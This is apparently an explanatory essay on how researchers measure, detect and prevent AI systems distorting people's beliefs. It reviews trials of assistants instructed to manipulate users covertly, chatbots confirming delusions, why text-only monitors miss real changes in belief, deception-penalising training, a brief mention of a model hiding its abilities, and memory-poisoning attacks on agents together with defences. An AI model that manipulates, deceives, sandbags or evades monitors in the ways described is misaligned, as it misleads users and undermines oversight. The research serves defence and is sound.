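Researchers can estimate the right-hand side without asking anybody for two ratings. They can toss a coin for each person to decide who talks to the chatbot, then average the ratings in each group. If there are many people, the two groups will be nearly alike in every other way, so the average rating among those who didn't talk to the chatbot estimates what the others' average would have been without it.

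An average can hide a great deal. Suppose the chatbot moves half the people up by ten points and the other half down by ten:

| | Rating without the chatbot | Rating with the chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| The other half | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If a chatbot moved half of its users' ratings of a statement from 45 to 55 and the other half's from 55 to 45, a trial would find no average effect. Looking at the individual ratings would not help, because half the people would answer 45 and half would answer 55 whether or not they had talked to the chatbot. A chatbot that affected nobody would produce the same data. Yet whether the statement is true or false, this chatbot would have moved half of its users away from the truth.

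Asking for a rating beforehand would reveal the pattern in this case, because researchers could look separately at people who started at 45. But they would still have only an average for that group. If the average rose by 10 points, everyone in the group may have risen by 10, or half may have risen by 20 while the rest did not change.

Researchers also can't attribute a change in one person's rating to the chatbot, because that person might have answered differently the second time anyway.

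### Assistants with hidden incentives

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a trial called PUPPET, in which 1,035 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom asked the language model GPT-4o for advice. Participants chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example, that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They rated the statement again after five to ten exchanges with the model.

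The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six versions of the assistant. Four versions had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt or a false sense of scarcity. The incentive was either harmful, such as making the user depend on the assistant, or prosocial, intended to promote human wellbeing. For each kind of incentive, one version used a profile of the participant's personality and values and the other did not. The other two versions had no hidden incentive, and only one used the profile.

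Harmful incentives worked, at least on reported beliefs. They roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief.

Across all six versions, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other. Most of these changes cancelled out, probably in part because the harmful and prosocial versions pushed people in different directions. The reported overall effect was 0.148 standard deviations, or only about 3 points, given that the changes had a standard deviation of 22.4 points. In a smaller trial with 115 people and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average change was almost the same, at 15.8 points.

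The average change of 15.7 points ignores direction, so random movements of the slider all count as positive numbers, and the average would be well above zero even if the conversations had no effect. It therefore does not measure how much the AI influenced participants. Because every participant talked to an assistant, the trial can isolate the effect of a hidden incentive, but not the effect of asking an AI system for advice.

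### What a transcript reveals

Companies that run chatbots have transcripts of millions of conversations, but usually no ratings. The PUPPET researchers therefore tested whether the text alone shows how much somebody's rating changed.

The researchers first had GPT-4o apply existing tests for manipulative, deceptive or unethical language to every conversation. Eight of the nine scores did not predict the size of the change in belief, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the assistant was overall, had a correlation of 0.14, which means it accounted for about 2% of the variation.

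These tests may still do what their designers intended. An obvious appeal to guilt can fail, and a calm remark that matches no known tactic can change somebody's mind. The outcome was also hard to predict because it combined people whom the assistant had persuaded with people whom it had put off, and some of the variation was random movement that nothing in the text could explain.

The researchers then asked four language models to predict each second rating from the transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating. Correlations between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's profile clearly improved only one model's predictions.

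A correlation of 0.46 is a real achievement, but it is of limited use for judging an individual. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the change. Without profiles, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong by 16.6 points, worse than predicting no change. All four models did modestly better than that baseline on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

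Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating rather than the conversation. The models had access to that rating, and a person who starts at 95 has much more room to go down than up.

Predictions like these could mislead even about the average change across a whole population, because the errors don't cancel out. On average, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low and Llama's were 2.8 points too high. If the true average change was about 3.3 points, a company relying on GPT-4o would have estimated 2 points and one relying on Llama would have estimated about 6. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

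A monitor that reads only text can detect when an assistant flatters or frightens its users, which is worth doing even when those tactics don't change anyone's mind. But on this evidence, it could not reliably identify the users whose minds had changed. It would also tend to miss harm that involves no manipulative language, such as a polite but false statement that the local clinic has closed.

### Tactics and their results

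Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how it affects the people it talks to. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

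They divided the participants in each study randomly into three groups:

- One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The remaining group didn't talk to a model. They read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

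The researchers measured the model's conduct by the share of its replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. They used another language model to count these replies, and did so only for the conversations about public policy.

The researchers recorded whether people became more convinced of a view they already leaned towards, whether they switched sides, and whether they would act on their view. In the finance studies, for example, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus on their choice. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The funds and campaign groups were fictional, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

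In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But the two versions' results did not differ significantly, and both did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, getting people to switch sides and getting them to sign the petition.

In the finance studies, both versions again beat the cards on most measures, and the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference only to how many people became more convinced of their existing view. For health, by contrast, the model with instructions to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards did. Without those instructions, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs.

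Individual tactics had mixed results too. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it vilified other groups or made them doubt what was going on around them. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between conduct and results, and that researchers need to measure both.

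Their results also depend on how they turned ratings into outcomes. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 has switched sides, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 has not, even though the model changed the second person's belief far more. Wu and colleagues measured both the size of the change and whether people switched sides, and the two did not always go together. Very confident AI responses moved people's ratings but were less effective at making people switch.

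The results depend on the comparison group, just as a definition of harm depends on the choice of baseline. The cards were also one-sided, so the study measured how much more persuasive the model was than biased cards, not how much it would influence someone who had read nothing. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. This may partly explain why the model looked weak on health.

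Participants in India were more likely than the others to commit to action on health and public policy, even though their ratings showed that fewer of them had become more convinced. Results from India differed significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested its model only in the United States could not assume its results would hold elsewhere.

### Warning people as they talk

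A trial can also test a remedy. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the third reply to warn that the assistant might be manipulative. DISARM then labelled the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click a label to see the suspect words, an explanation of how the tactic might be affecting them, and the hidden goal it served.

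On average, people with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so the warnings did not leave people less sure.

Because the warnings were assigned at random, the 12-point difference is good evidence that the warnings affected people's answers. The 15.3 figure is harder to interpret because participants chose from topics they had rated especially low at the start. Some of those ratings were low partly by chance, so they would tend to rise the second time even if nobody had tried to persuade anyone. This affects both groups in the same way, so it does not explain the difference between them.

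The warnings may have changed what people reported more than what they believed. A person who has just read that the assistant is trying to sell them on risky investments knows which answer would make them look gullible. The groups differed by half a standard deviation, slightly less than the average effect that de Quidt and colleagues produced by telling participants that a certain response would do the researchers a favour.

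The trial also cannot show whether warnings would stop people from accepting good advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative assistant.

A company could not easily copy DISARM, because its labels came from a plan the assistant wrote before each reply, not from the text of the conversation. The plan named the tactic the assistant was going to use, and the interface displayed it. The researchers had tried labeling tactics with a language model that read only the text, but it hardly worked. Its agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two readers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

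Users' replies also give some evidence of changes in belief. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent to the assistant. About 40% showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives, despite the warnings. People who went along with the assistant more often tended to move further towards its goal, but the correlation was only 0.28, and someone can write "OK, thank you" without being convinced.

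### Counting cases in ordinary use

These trials used assistants that researchers had set up to mislead people. Companies have searched their own chat logs to find out how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show "possible signs" of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which would make about 560,000 people a week.

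The estimate counts users whose messages contain certain signs. It does not count diagnoses or show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition. Some people with psychosis would write to any available chatbot, and the count would include a person whom ChatGPT had calmed down.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read and classify the conversations. The models classified 0.076% of them, or about 1,140, as having severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

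Where they found moderate or severe potential, they also looked for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a false claim. They found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720. In some of these, people ended relationships or lost money after coming to believe in elaborate conspiracies.

Some of these percentages look alike, but they count different things:

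| Source | Estimate | Share of what | What the classifier looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users active in a week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | 0.01% | Messages | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations | Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Conversations | Signs in the text that the user adopted a distorted belief |

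Only the last of these estimates is about beliefs that a conversation may have changed, and even that one relies on the classifier's guesses about the facts. In conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If Claude agrees that a user's boyfriend has lost interest, the transcript does not show whether he has.

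User feedback is little help in detecting distorted beliefs, because people don't complain about a belief they still hold. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief received more approval than average. Conversations in which users acted on Claude's advice and regretted it received less, since people do complain about advice they regret.

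Logs also show trends but not their causes. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The increase may have come from new Claude models, which were released at about that time, from more vulnerable people starting to leave ratings, or from users becoming more willing to discuss their problems. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because users had not been randomly assigned to models.

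### How far to trust a rare alarm

When a problem is rare, even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI makes this point by comparing its own system to medical tests for rare diseases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has a million conversations and seriously misleads the user in 500 of them. A monitor catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It therefore flags 450 conversations correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only 31% of its alarms are right. If a company reported the number of alarms as the number of seriously misleading conversations, its figure would be nearly three times the true one.

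That calculation assumes that somebody knows how accurate the monitor is. In practice, the company sees only the 1,450 alarms. That number depends on three unknowns:

alarms = (harmful cases × share caught) + (other conversations × share wrongly flagged)

Very different situations give the same result:

| Harmful cases per million | Share caught | Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | Alarms |
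|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.145% | 1,450 |
| 500 | 90% | 0.1% | 1,450 |
| 2,900 | 50% | 0% | 1,450 |
| 14,500 | 10% | 0% | 1,450 |

This is another identifiability problem, and no number of additional conversations would solve it. For some of the users, the company needs evidence of their beliefs that does not come from the monitor.

Neither company's estimate is based on evidence of that kind. To check their main classifier, Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with those of one person who read 50 of the same conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one step of each other on a four-step scale 96% of the time. This shows that the classifier rates transcripts much as a person does. But if a user accepts a false claim without saying so and closes the window, both the classifier and the human reader will probably miss the change in belief.

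The researchers had a weaker check on the classifier for adopted beliefs, because they had only a handful of clear examples to adjust it on. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. It flagged only 0.048% of them, which limits how many it could have wrongly flagged, but all 720 flags could still be wrong. The researchers also call their figure a likely lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to mention it. That is plausible, but the figure is a lower bound only if the classifier misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

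The most direct independent check would be to ask users, including those the monitor did not flag. Suppose the company in the invented example surveyed people from 10,000 unflagged conversations. The survey would probably find one case or none if there were 500 harmful cases per million, about 15 if there were 2,900, and about 130 if there were 14,500. It could detect a monitor that was missing nearly everything. But if 1% of people misread the question or answered carelessly, they would add about 100 false cases. The company would also need to know which false beliefs to ask about, and whether people had held them before the conversation.

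A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. A company can randomly assign users to one of two versions of an assistant and compare how often the monitor raises an alarm. The company does not need to know the monitor's error rates, as long as they are the same for both versions and the monitor is more likely to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. Suppose the new version halves the number of harmful cases from 500 to 250 per million. Alarms would still fall, but only from about 1,450 to 1,225 per million, because most of the original alarms were false.

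The condition that the error rates stay the same can easily fail. In some of the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, Claude told users in capital letters that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". If a new version agreed more calmly but convinced just as many people, the monitor would flag fewer conversations even though users were no better off.

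## Designing AI systems that avoid harming beliefs they cannot see

Instead of only monitoring for harm after it happens, designers can try to prevent it by building systems that predict how their own actions will affect people. In 2023, Klassen and colleagues proposed a way to do this for a robot that has no access to anyone's beliefs.

One approach to avoiding harm to beliefs builds on an earlier method for avoiding physical side effects. A robot earns its usual reward for doing its own task, plus a final reward that depends on how well the next person to use the room can expect to do. Leaving a puddle on the floor or moving the dishes somewhere nobody will look for them lowers the final reward. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) suggests making this concern for other people's wellbeing and freedom to act a general aim for AI systems that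 work with little supervision.

### What the robot is rewarded for

The robot works until its task is done, and then the human takes over. The robot can see everything, but the human sees only part of the room. On each step the robot receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight α₁. On its last step it also receives

γ × α₂ × E[*V*(*h*, *s*)]

Here *s* is the true state of the room when the robot finishes, and *h* is the human's history, everything the human has observed up to then. *V*(*h*, *s*) is the total reward the human can expect from that point on. The robot does not know exactly what the human wants or will do, so E averages *V* over the possibilities, weighted by probability. The weight α₂ sets how much the human's reward counts, and γ discounts later rewards.

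*V* has to depend on both the history and the state. Suppose the robot has moved the dishes from the right-hand cupboard to the corner one. A human who watched will go straight to the corner, while one who didn't see the move will open the right-hand cupboard first and then have to search. The room is in the same state in both cases, so a formula that used only the state would leave out the harm from the false belief.

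The history alone does not determine *V* either. A human who saw nothing will open the right-hand cupboard whether or not the dishes are there, but will find them only if they are. People act on what they have observed, but the result also depends on the true state. *V* therefore includes the harm from acting on a false belief, although its formula has no term for beliefs.

### Five experiments in a kitchen

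Klassen and colleagues tested the method in their simulated kitchen. The robot has to fetch utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, cook a meal, put everything down in either cupboard and leave. The human then comes in to do their own task. Whoever performs an action loses one point for it.

The researchers compared three robots. One had no extra reward. Another had the extra reward but assumed that the human could see everything. The third used the full method, which takes account of what the human cannot see. For each robot, the table gives the number of points the human lost because of what it had done:

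| Experiment | Unmodified robot | Robot that assumes the human sees everything | Full method | Extra cost to the robot using the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The human needs dishes and will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B. The human needs utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C. The human needs dishes and will check only one cupboard | Human's task fails | 0 | 0 | 4 |
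| D. The floor is wet and a sign warns of it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| E. A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

In the first three experiments, the robot assigns equal probability to the human wanting dishes or utensils. The unmodified robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot using the full method loses four extra points by putting each item back where the human expects it. In experiment C, this robot's model of the human is wrong, because the human gives up after one cupboard, but the error does no harm because the dishes are in the first place the human looks.

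The robot that assumes the human sees everything leaves all the items in the right-hand cupboard, since a person who could see through the doors would reach them fastest there. It does well in A and C only because the dishes belong in that cupboard.

In experiment D, the shortest route across the kitchen knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign. The human can't see that the floor is wet, so without the sign they slip and lose ten points. The full method sends the robot around the sign. Klassen and colleagues explain in the 2022 version of their paper that assuming the human sees everything gives the robot no reason to leave the sign standing, because such a human would notice the water without it.

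In experiment E, the unmodified robot leaves a cupboard open. The human, who only needed the fridge, sees food in the cupboard but not that it has expired. They lose three points on the detour and five more by getting sick. The robot using the full method takes one extra step to close the door, which protects the human by preventing a true belief, that there is food in the cupboard. This is enough in the simulation because the human's reward stops when they leave the kitchen. A real person might open the same cupboard the next day, so a note on the food would have served them better.

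These results also depend on the weight α₂, which the researchers set at 4.01, with α₁ and γ both at 1. If the robot puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, the human loses one point if they need utensils, or half a point on average. The robot will take two extra steps to avoid this loss at a weight of 4.01, but would not take even one at a weight of 1. Whoever chooses the weight therefore decides how much inconvenience people have to put up with.

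A much simpler rule would apparently have worked just as well. A robot told to leave the kitchen exactly as it found it would have returned the dishes and utensils, walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. The experiments show that the method can work, but not that a robot needs a model of the human to avoid these harms. A model would be more useful where the robot cannot put things back, or where doing so would waste time. If the human had watched the robot move the dishes, for example, the full method could have left them in their new place.

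### What takes the place of observation

The robot does not need to find out what the human believes to avoid misleading them, because its programmers told it what the human could see, what they might want and how they would search. Klassen and colleagues call finding a better source for this information an important challenge. One candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from what they do, but many combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour.

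Not knowing whether a belief explains someone's behavior is a less serious problem here than it was for the observers of bets and walks. If someone always opens the right-hand cupboard first, the robot should put the dishes there whether the person believes they are inside or is just following a habit. The explanation matters when the robot considers doing something new, such as leaving a note that the dishes have moved. The note would help someone who acts on a belief, but someone who opens the cupboard out of habit might not stop to read it.

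The 2022 paper suggests that a robot could work out the human's likely behaviour by simulation. For each of a range of goals the human might have, the robot would learn by trial and error how best to achieve it while seeing only what the human can see. This assumes that the human can perform the same actions as the robot, and that the robot knows what the human can observe. The simulated humans would also tend to search sensibly, unlike the human in experiment C.

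Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, replace the supplied model with the agent's own experience. Their simulated agent crosses a grid containing large vats, and learns how bad it is to be trapped in one by getting trapped. It estimates how another trapped agent is doing by imagining itself in the same position. In a layout where a rescue required a detour, it freed the trapped agent 99.8% of the time, while an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination never did.

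The experiment did not include false beliefs, and this approach would need a further step to deal with them. If a robot can see into every cupboard and imagines itself in the human's place, it will imagine someone who knows where the dishes are, which is the same mistake made by the robot that assumed the human could see everything. To imagine the human correctly, it would have to leave out what the human does not know.

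The extra reward can also encourage a robot to do people favours. For designers who only want to prevent harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest capping it, so that the robot gets no credit for leaving the human better off than they were at the start. But if gas was already leaking when the robot arrived, a warning would leave the human better off than at the start, so the robot would get no credit for giving one.

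### False beliefs that cost nothing

The method's most important limit is that it penalises a false belief only when the belief is expected to reduce the human's reward. If the human will never need the dishes again, the robot incurs no penalty for moving them and leaving the human with a false belief about where they are. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no direct way to penalize causing false beliefs". The method also cannot easily represent a human whose only aim is to find something out, such as where an object is.

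Even if false beliefs are bad only because of their consequences, a robot can account only for the consequences it foresees. The human may act on a false belief about the dishes by telling a guest where they are, or by deciding next month to sell them. A robot that predicts only what will happen in the kitchen will treat many false beliefs as harmless when they are not.

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith describe a method that can count false beliefs directly. It uses automated planning, in which a program takes a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner tracks each agent's beliefs as well as the physical facts. Users can add epistemic preferences, which are beliefs they want agents to have or lack when the plan ends. Each preference has a weight, and the best plan reaches the goal with the highest total weight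 of satisfied preferences.

A misconception here is an agent's false belief. Suppose a designer gives a weight of −5 to the human having a misconception about where the dishes are. If the robot cooks the meal and leaves the dishes in the corner without telling the human, the plan scores −5. If it also tells the human, the plan scores 0, so the planner chooses to tell the human even if nobody will ever use the dishes again.

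In one of the standard puzzles used to test the planner, four agents each start with a secret and can move around and make announcements, which may be false. The planner needed only 4 steps to reach the goal when it ignored what else the agents believed. When it also had to give as many agents as possible correct beliefs about the secrets, it needed 11 steps, and 15 of the 16 possible beliefs came out correct.

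Every preference in the experiments had a weight of +1, so in the runs with misconception preferences the planner searched for plans that left agents with false beliefs. For the same puzzle, it found a 7-step plan that created 11 of them. To discourage deception, a designer would have to make the weight negative, which the experiments did not test. Someone who wanted to deceive could just as easily leave it positive.

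A planner also can't check whether its preferences have been satisfied, because they all concern its own beliefs about what others believe. If the robot announces that the dishes have moved but the human is wearing headphones, the planner may record that the human now knows and count the plan as a complete success, although the human is still wrong. If the planner itself is wrong about where the dishes are, it will try to give the human the same false belief and count that as a success too.

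Someone also has to decide which beliefs to include. The researchers suggest that a planner could automatically generate general preferences, such as that everyone should have correct beliefs about everything. This would be safe for beliefs about dishes, but it would also lead a robot to reveal secrets, such as a surprise party or its owner's new password, to the whole household. The researchers' own examples include moving an object so that Bob knows where it is but Alice does not.

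### Asking a language model what people will believe

Klassen and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might replace handwritten descriptions of people's beliefs. A robot could describe the situation to the model and ask what the human would think.

Language models are good at the usual test of inferring beliefs, in which a character in a story misses an important event and the reader has to say what the character believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which GPT-4 matched human performance on such stories. It also describes experiments in which Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, but models often failed to take this into account. Later work found that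 many of these errors went away when the story spelled out what the change meant. The models could represent beliefs but had not inferred what the character could see.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how models get these answers. In the model studied most closely, one group of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a separate group retrieves the answer. The paper presents evidence that this ability is general and also applies to out-of-date photographs, but leaves open whether models have further mechanisms just for beliefs. For a robot that has moved some dishes, a general ability might be enough, since the human's belief about where they are is out of date in much the same way as a photograph.

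Several recent systems try to keep the information a model has separate from what a person knows. *MindPower* (2025) instructs a model acting as a household robot to write down the human's inferred belief and the actual state of the world before it chooses an action. *Who Knows What* (2026) keeps a separate store of what each person could have seen and labels statements by speaker. If Mary tells Michael the carrot is in the fridge, the system records that she said so, not that the carrot is there.

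Predictions of belief can also become part of a model's training. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves a listener from the truth:

misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth beforehand) / number of statements by the speaker

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Each credence is 0.5 away from the truth, so the total distance is 1. If the seller says only that there is a garage, and the buyer's credence in it rises to 0.9, the total distance becomes 1.4. The misalignment is the increase, 0.4. The false belief counts even if the buyer doesn't own a car.

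Since nobody can read the buyer's credences, another language model estimates them from the conversation. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with this measure and at 0.67 with a simple count of deceptive statements.

The researchers then trained a small Llama model to play the seller, with a penalty for misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. Its success at the seller's task was 0.40, compared with 0.53. That is a drop of about a quarter, which might matter to a company selling houses, though Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider it a significant sacrifice.

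The buyer in these conversations was also a language model, so the experiment did not measure whether the trained seller would mislead people less. Training against an estimate of the buyer's beliefs can teach the seller to phrase things so that the estimating model reports accurate beliefs, even if real buyers are misled. The formula also does not penalize the seller for omissions. A seller who never mentions the missing garage scores zero, because the buyer's beliefs remain as far from the truth as before.

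### Simulated readers and real ones

Before relying on such predictions, designers need to compare them with what real people come to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model to write long answers using forecasts from a simulated reader, another language model that gave probabilities after reading each answer. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) did something similar for science news and also tested human readers.

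The researchers first had 30 students answer questions about research findings before and after reading about them. The students could choose "I do not know", which separates ignorance from a false belief. The researchers then tried to make a language model answer as the students had. When they told it only to answer the questions, it got far too many right and never chose "I do not know". Telling it to play different kinds of student hardly helped.

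The simulation became much more realistic when the model had to answer from a short summary of what a reader might remember, could answer "don't know", and gave a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one. The overall proportions of right, wrong and "don't know" answers then came close to the students', but the correlation between simulated and actual learning was still only 0.26. The simulated reader had much the same fault as the robot that assumed the human could see everything, because it started with information that a real reader would not have.

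Soós and colleagues used the simulated readers to select articles for training a news writer, then compared it with the best alternative system. Real readers answered 88.1% of questions correctly after reading the new system's articles, compared with 85.5% for the alternative. But the new system's readers had also known slightly more beforehand, so they learned only about one percentage point more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A measure that allows for how much each reader had left to learn did show a significant improvement. The simulation correctly predicted which system would do better overall but predicted results for individual topics poorly, and the researchers advise against using it in place of human readers.

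That pattern fits the trial in which language models read transcripts of advice and predicted individual changes in belief only slightly better than if they had always guessed no change. Such predictions may help a designer choose between two versions of an assistant, but they are much less useful to an assistant deciding whether the person it is talking to has misunderstood.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. *MIMESIS* (2026), a project that trains models to imitate users, points out that chat logs generally record what people write but not how they understand the replies. The project added conversations in which users had reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the answers. A predictor trained on such data learns what people say they thought, so it inherits the weaknesses of self-reports.

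### Records for teams of AI agents

When AI agents keep notes, designers can control what goes into the notes and have less need to predict the agents' beliefs. Li and colleagues propose a system in which agents must justify each change to their stored beliefs before it takes effect. They define a belief as a claim that an agent has stored and may act on, regardless of what happens inside the language model.

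Each entry records how strongly the agent holds the claim, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is and how open the claim is to manipulation. A change then goes through three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads an incoming message and suggests a change, together with the evidence for it.
2. **Verify.** The system checks where the evidence came from. If several sources trace back to the same origin, it counts them as one.
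3. **Commit.** The system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it, and logs the decision.

The second stage would catch the coding agents that treated one failed upload as two independent reports of a size limit. At the third stage, the size of a change in strength cannot exceed

η × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the agent's current uncertainty about the claim and *r* measures signs of pressure, such as urgency or emotional language. The number η sets the overall scale. If η is 1, *Q* is 0.8, *u* is 0.5 and there is no pressure, the belief can change by up to 0.4. If the same evidence arrives in a very pushy message with an *r* of 0.75, the limit falls to 0.1.

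Under this rule, the more uncertain an agent is, the less it can change its mind, even though people who are unsure normally have the most to learn from good evidence. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system with the opposite policy, in which beliefs are easier to change the more weakly they are held. This lets a hostile user rewrite any weakly held belief without supporting evidence, although the system logs every revision it accepts or resists.

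Li and colleagues tested their system on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, using attacks that lasted four rounds. Some attacks repeated one claim through several sources with a common origin. Others changed a trusted source's claims a little at a time. The researchers counted how many harmful changes reached the agent's memory, and how many legitimate ones the defence blocked:

| Defence | Harmful changes stored (of 240) | Legitimate changes blocked (of 219) |
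|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of approved sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that judges sources | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Full system without checks for shared origins and accumulated changes | 74 | 0 |

This is a strong result, but the attacks exploited the weaknesses that the system's checks were designed to find. Without those checks, the rest of the system made no difference. In a simpler test, where attackers tried to make an agent use a harmful tool, a list of approved tools stopped every attack, as did the full system. Li and colleagues leave forged origins and corrupted lists of sources for later tests.

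Blocking more attacks can also mean blocking more harmless material. In a test with deceptive requests that included images, the system let through 8.2% of unsafe responses and blocked 2.5% of harmless ones. A stricter check by a language model let through 3.7% of unsafe responses but blocked 25.1% of harmless ones. Another language model judged which responses were unsafe, and its judgments were least reliable when a model was hiding its abilities.

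Checking every belief also takes time and computing power, which Li and colleagues have yet to measure. Recording the reasons for each conclusion may reduce both, because an agent then needs to recheck a conclusion only when one of its reasons is in doubt. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks in its main test. It also explains why a log of accurate entries is not enough. An entry that is correct when an agent writes it can become wrong because of something that happens elsewhere, as the owner's belief did when the flatmate ate the cake.

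*PACMI* (2026) traces this idea to the "truth maintenance systems" of the 1970s, which stored the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed. Those programs worked with formal statements whose connections were explicit. Agents now keep notes in ordinary language, so a language model has to infer which notes depend on which, and it may get this wrong. An agent can also lose the reasons for its conclusions when it condenses its notes. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, information about sources is usually lost first.

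Even complete records would not show that a belief is true. Li and colleagues treat the truthfulness of sources as a separate problem, so an honest mistake by a reliable source can still pass every check. The records also cover only what agents have stored, which may differ from what the underlying model will act on.

Extending such records to people would be more troubling. To decide whether a message manipulates someone, the system would need to estimate which of that person's beliefs are easiest to change. Li and colleagues warn that these estimates could threaten mental privacy, and that a platform could use them to influence people. They recommend keeping such records only briefly, limiting who can use them and for what, and letting people contest them.

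## Correcting beliefs and assigning responsibility without seeing them

Suppose an assistant tells 10,000 people in one city that a clinic has closed, when it has only moved to the next street. The company that runs the assistant discovers the mistake a week later. Its logs show who received the false statement, but not who read it, who believed it, how firmly they believed it, or what they inferred from it. One user may have cancelled an appointment, and another may have decided that the city's health service is running out of money.

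### Whom to tell

The company could send a correction to everyone who received the statement. Or it could guess from people's later messages who was misled, and write only to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of the 10,000 believe the clinic has closed. A monitor flags 60% of these people, and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| Policy | Misled people told | Misled people missed | Others told needlessly |
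|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone who received the statement | 2,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
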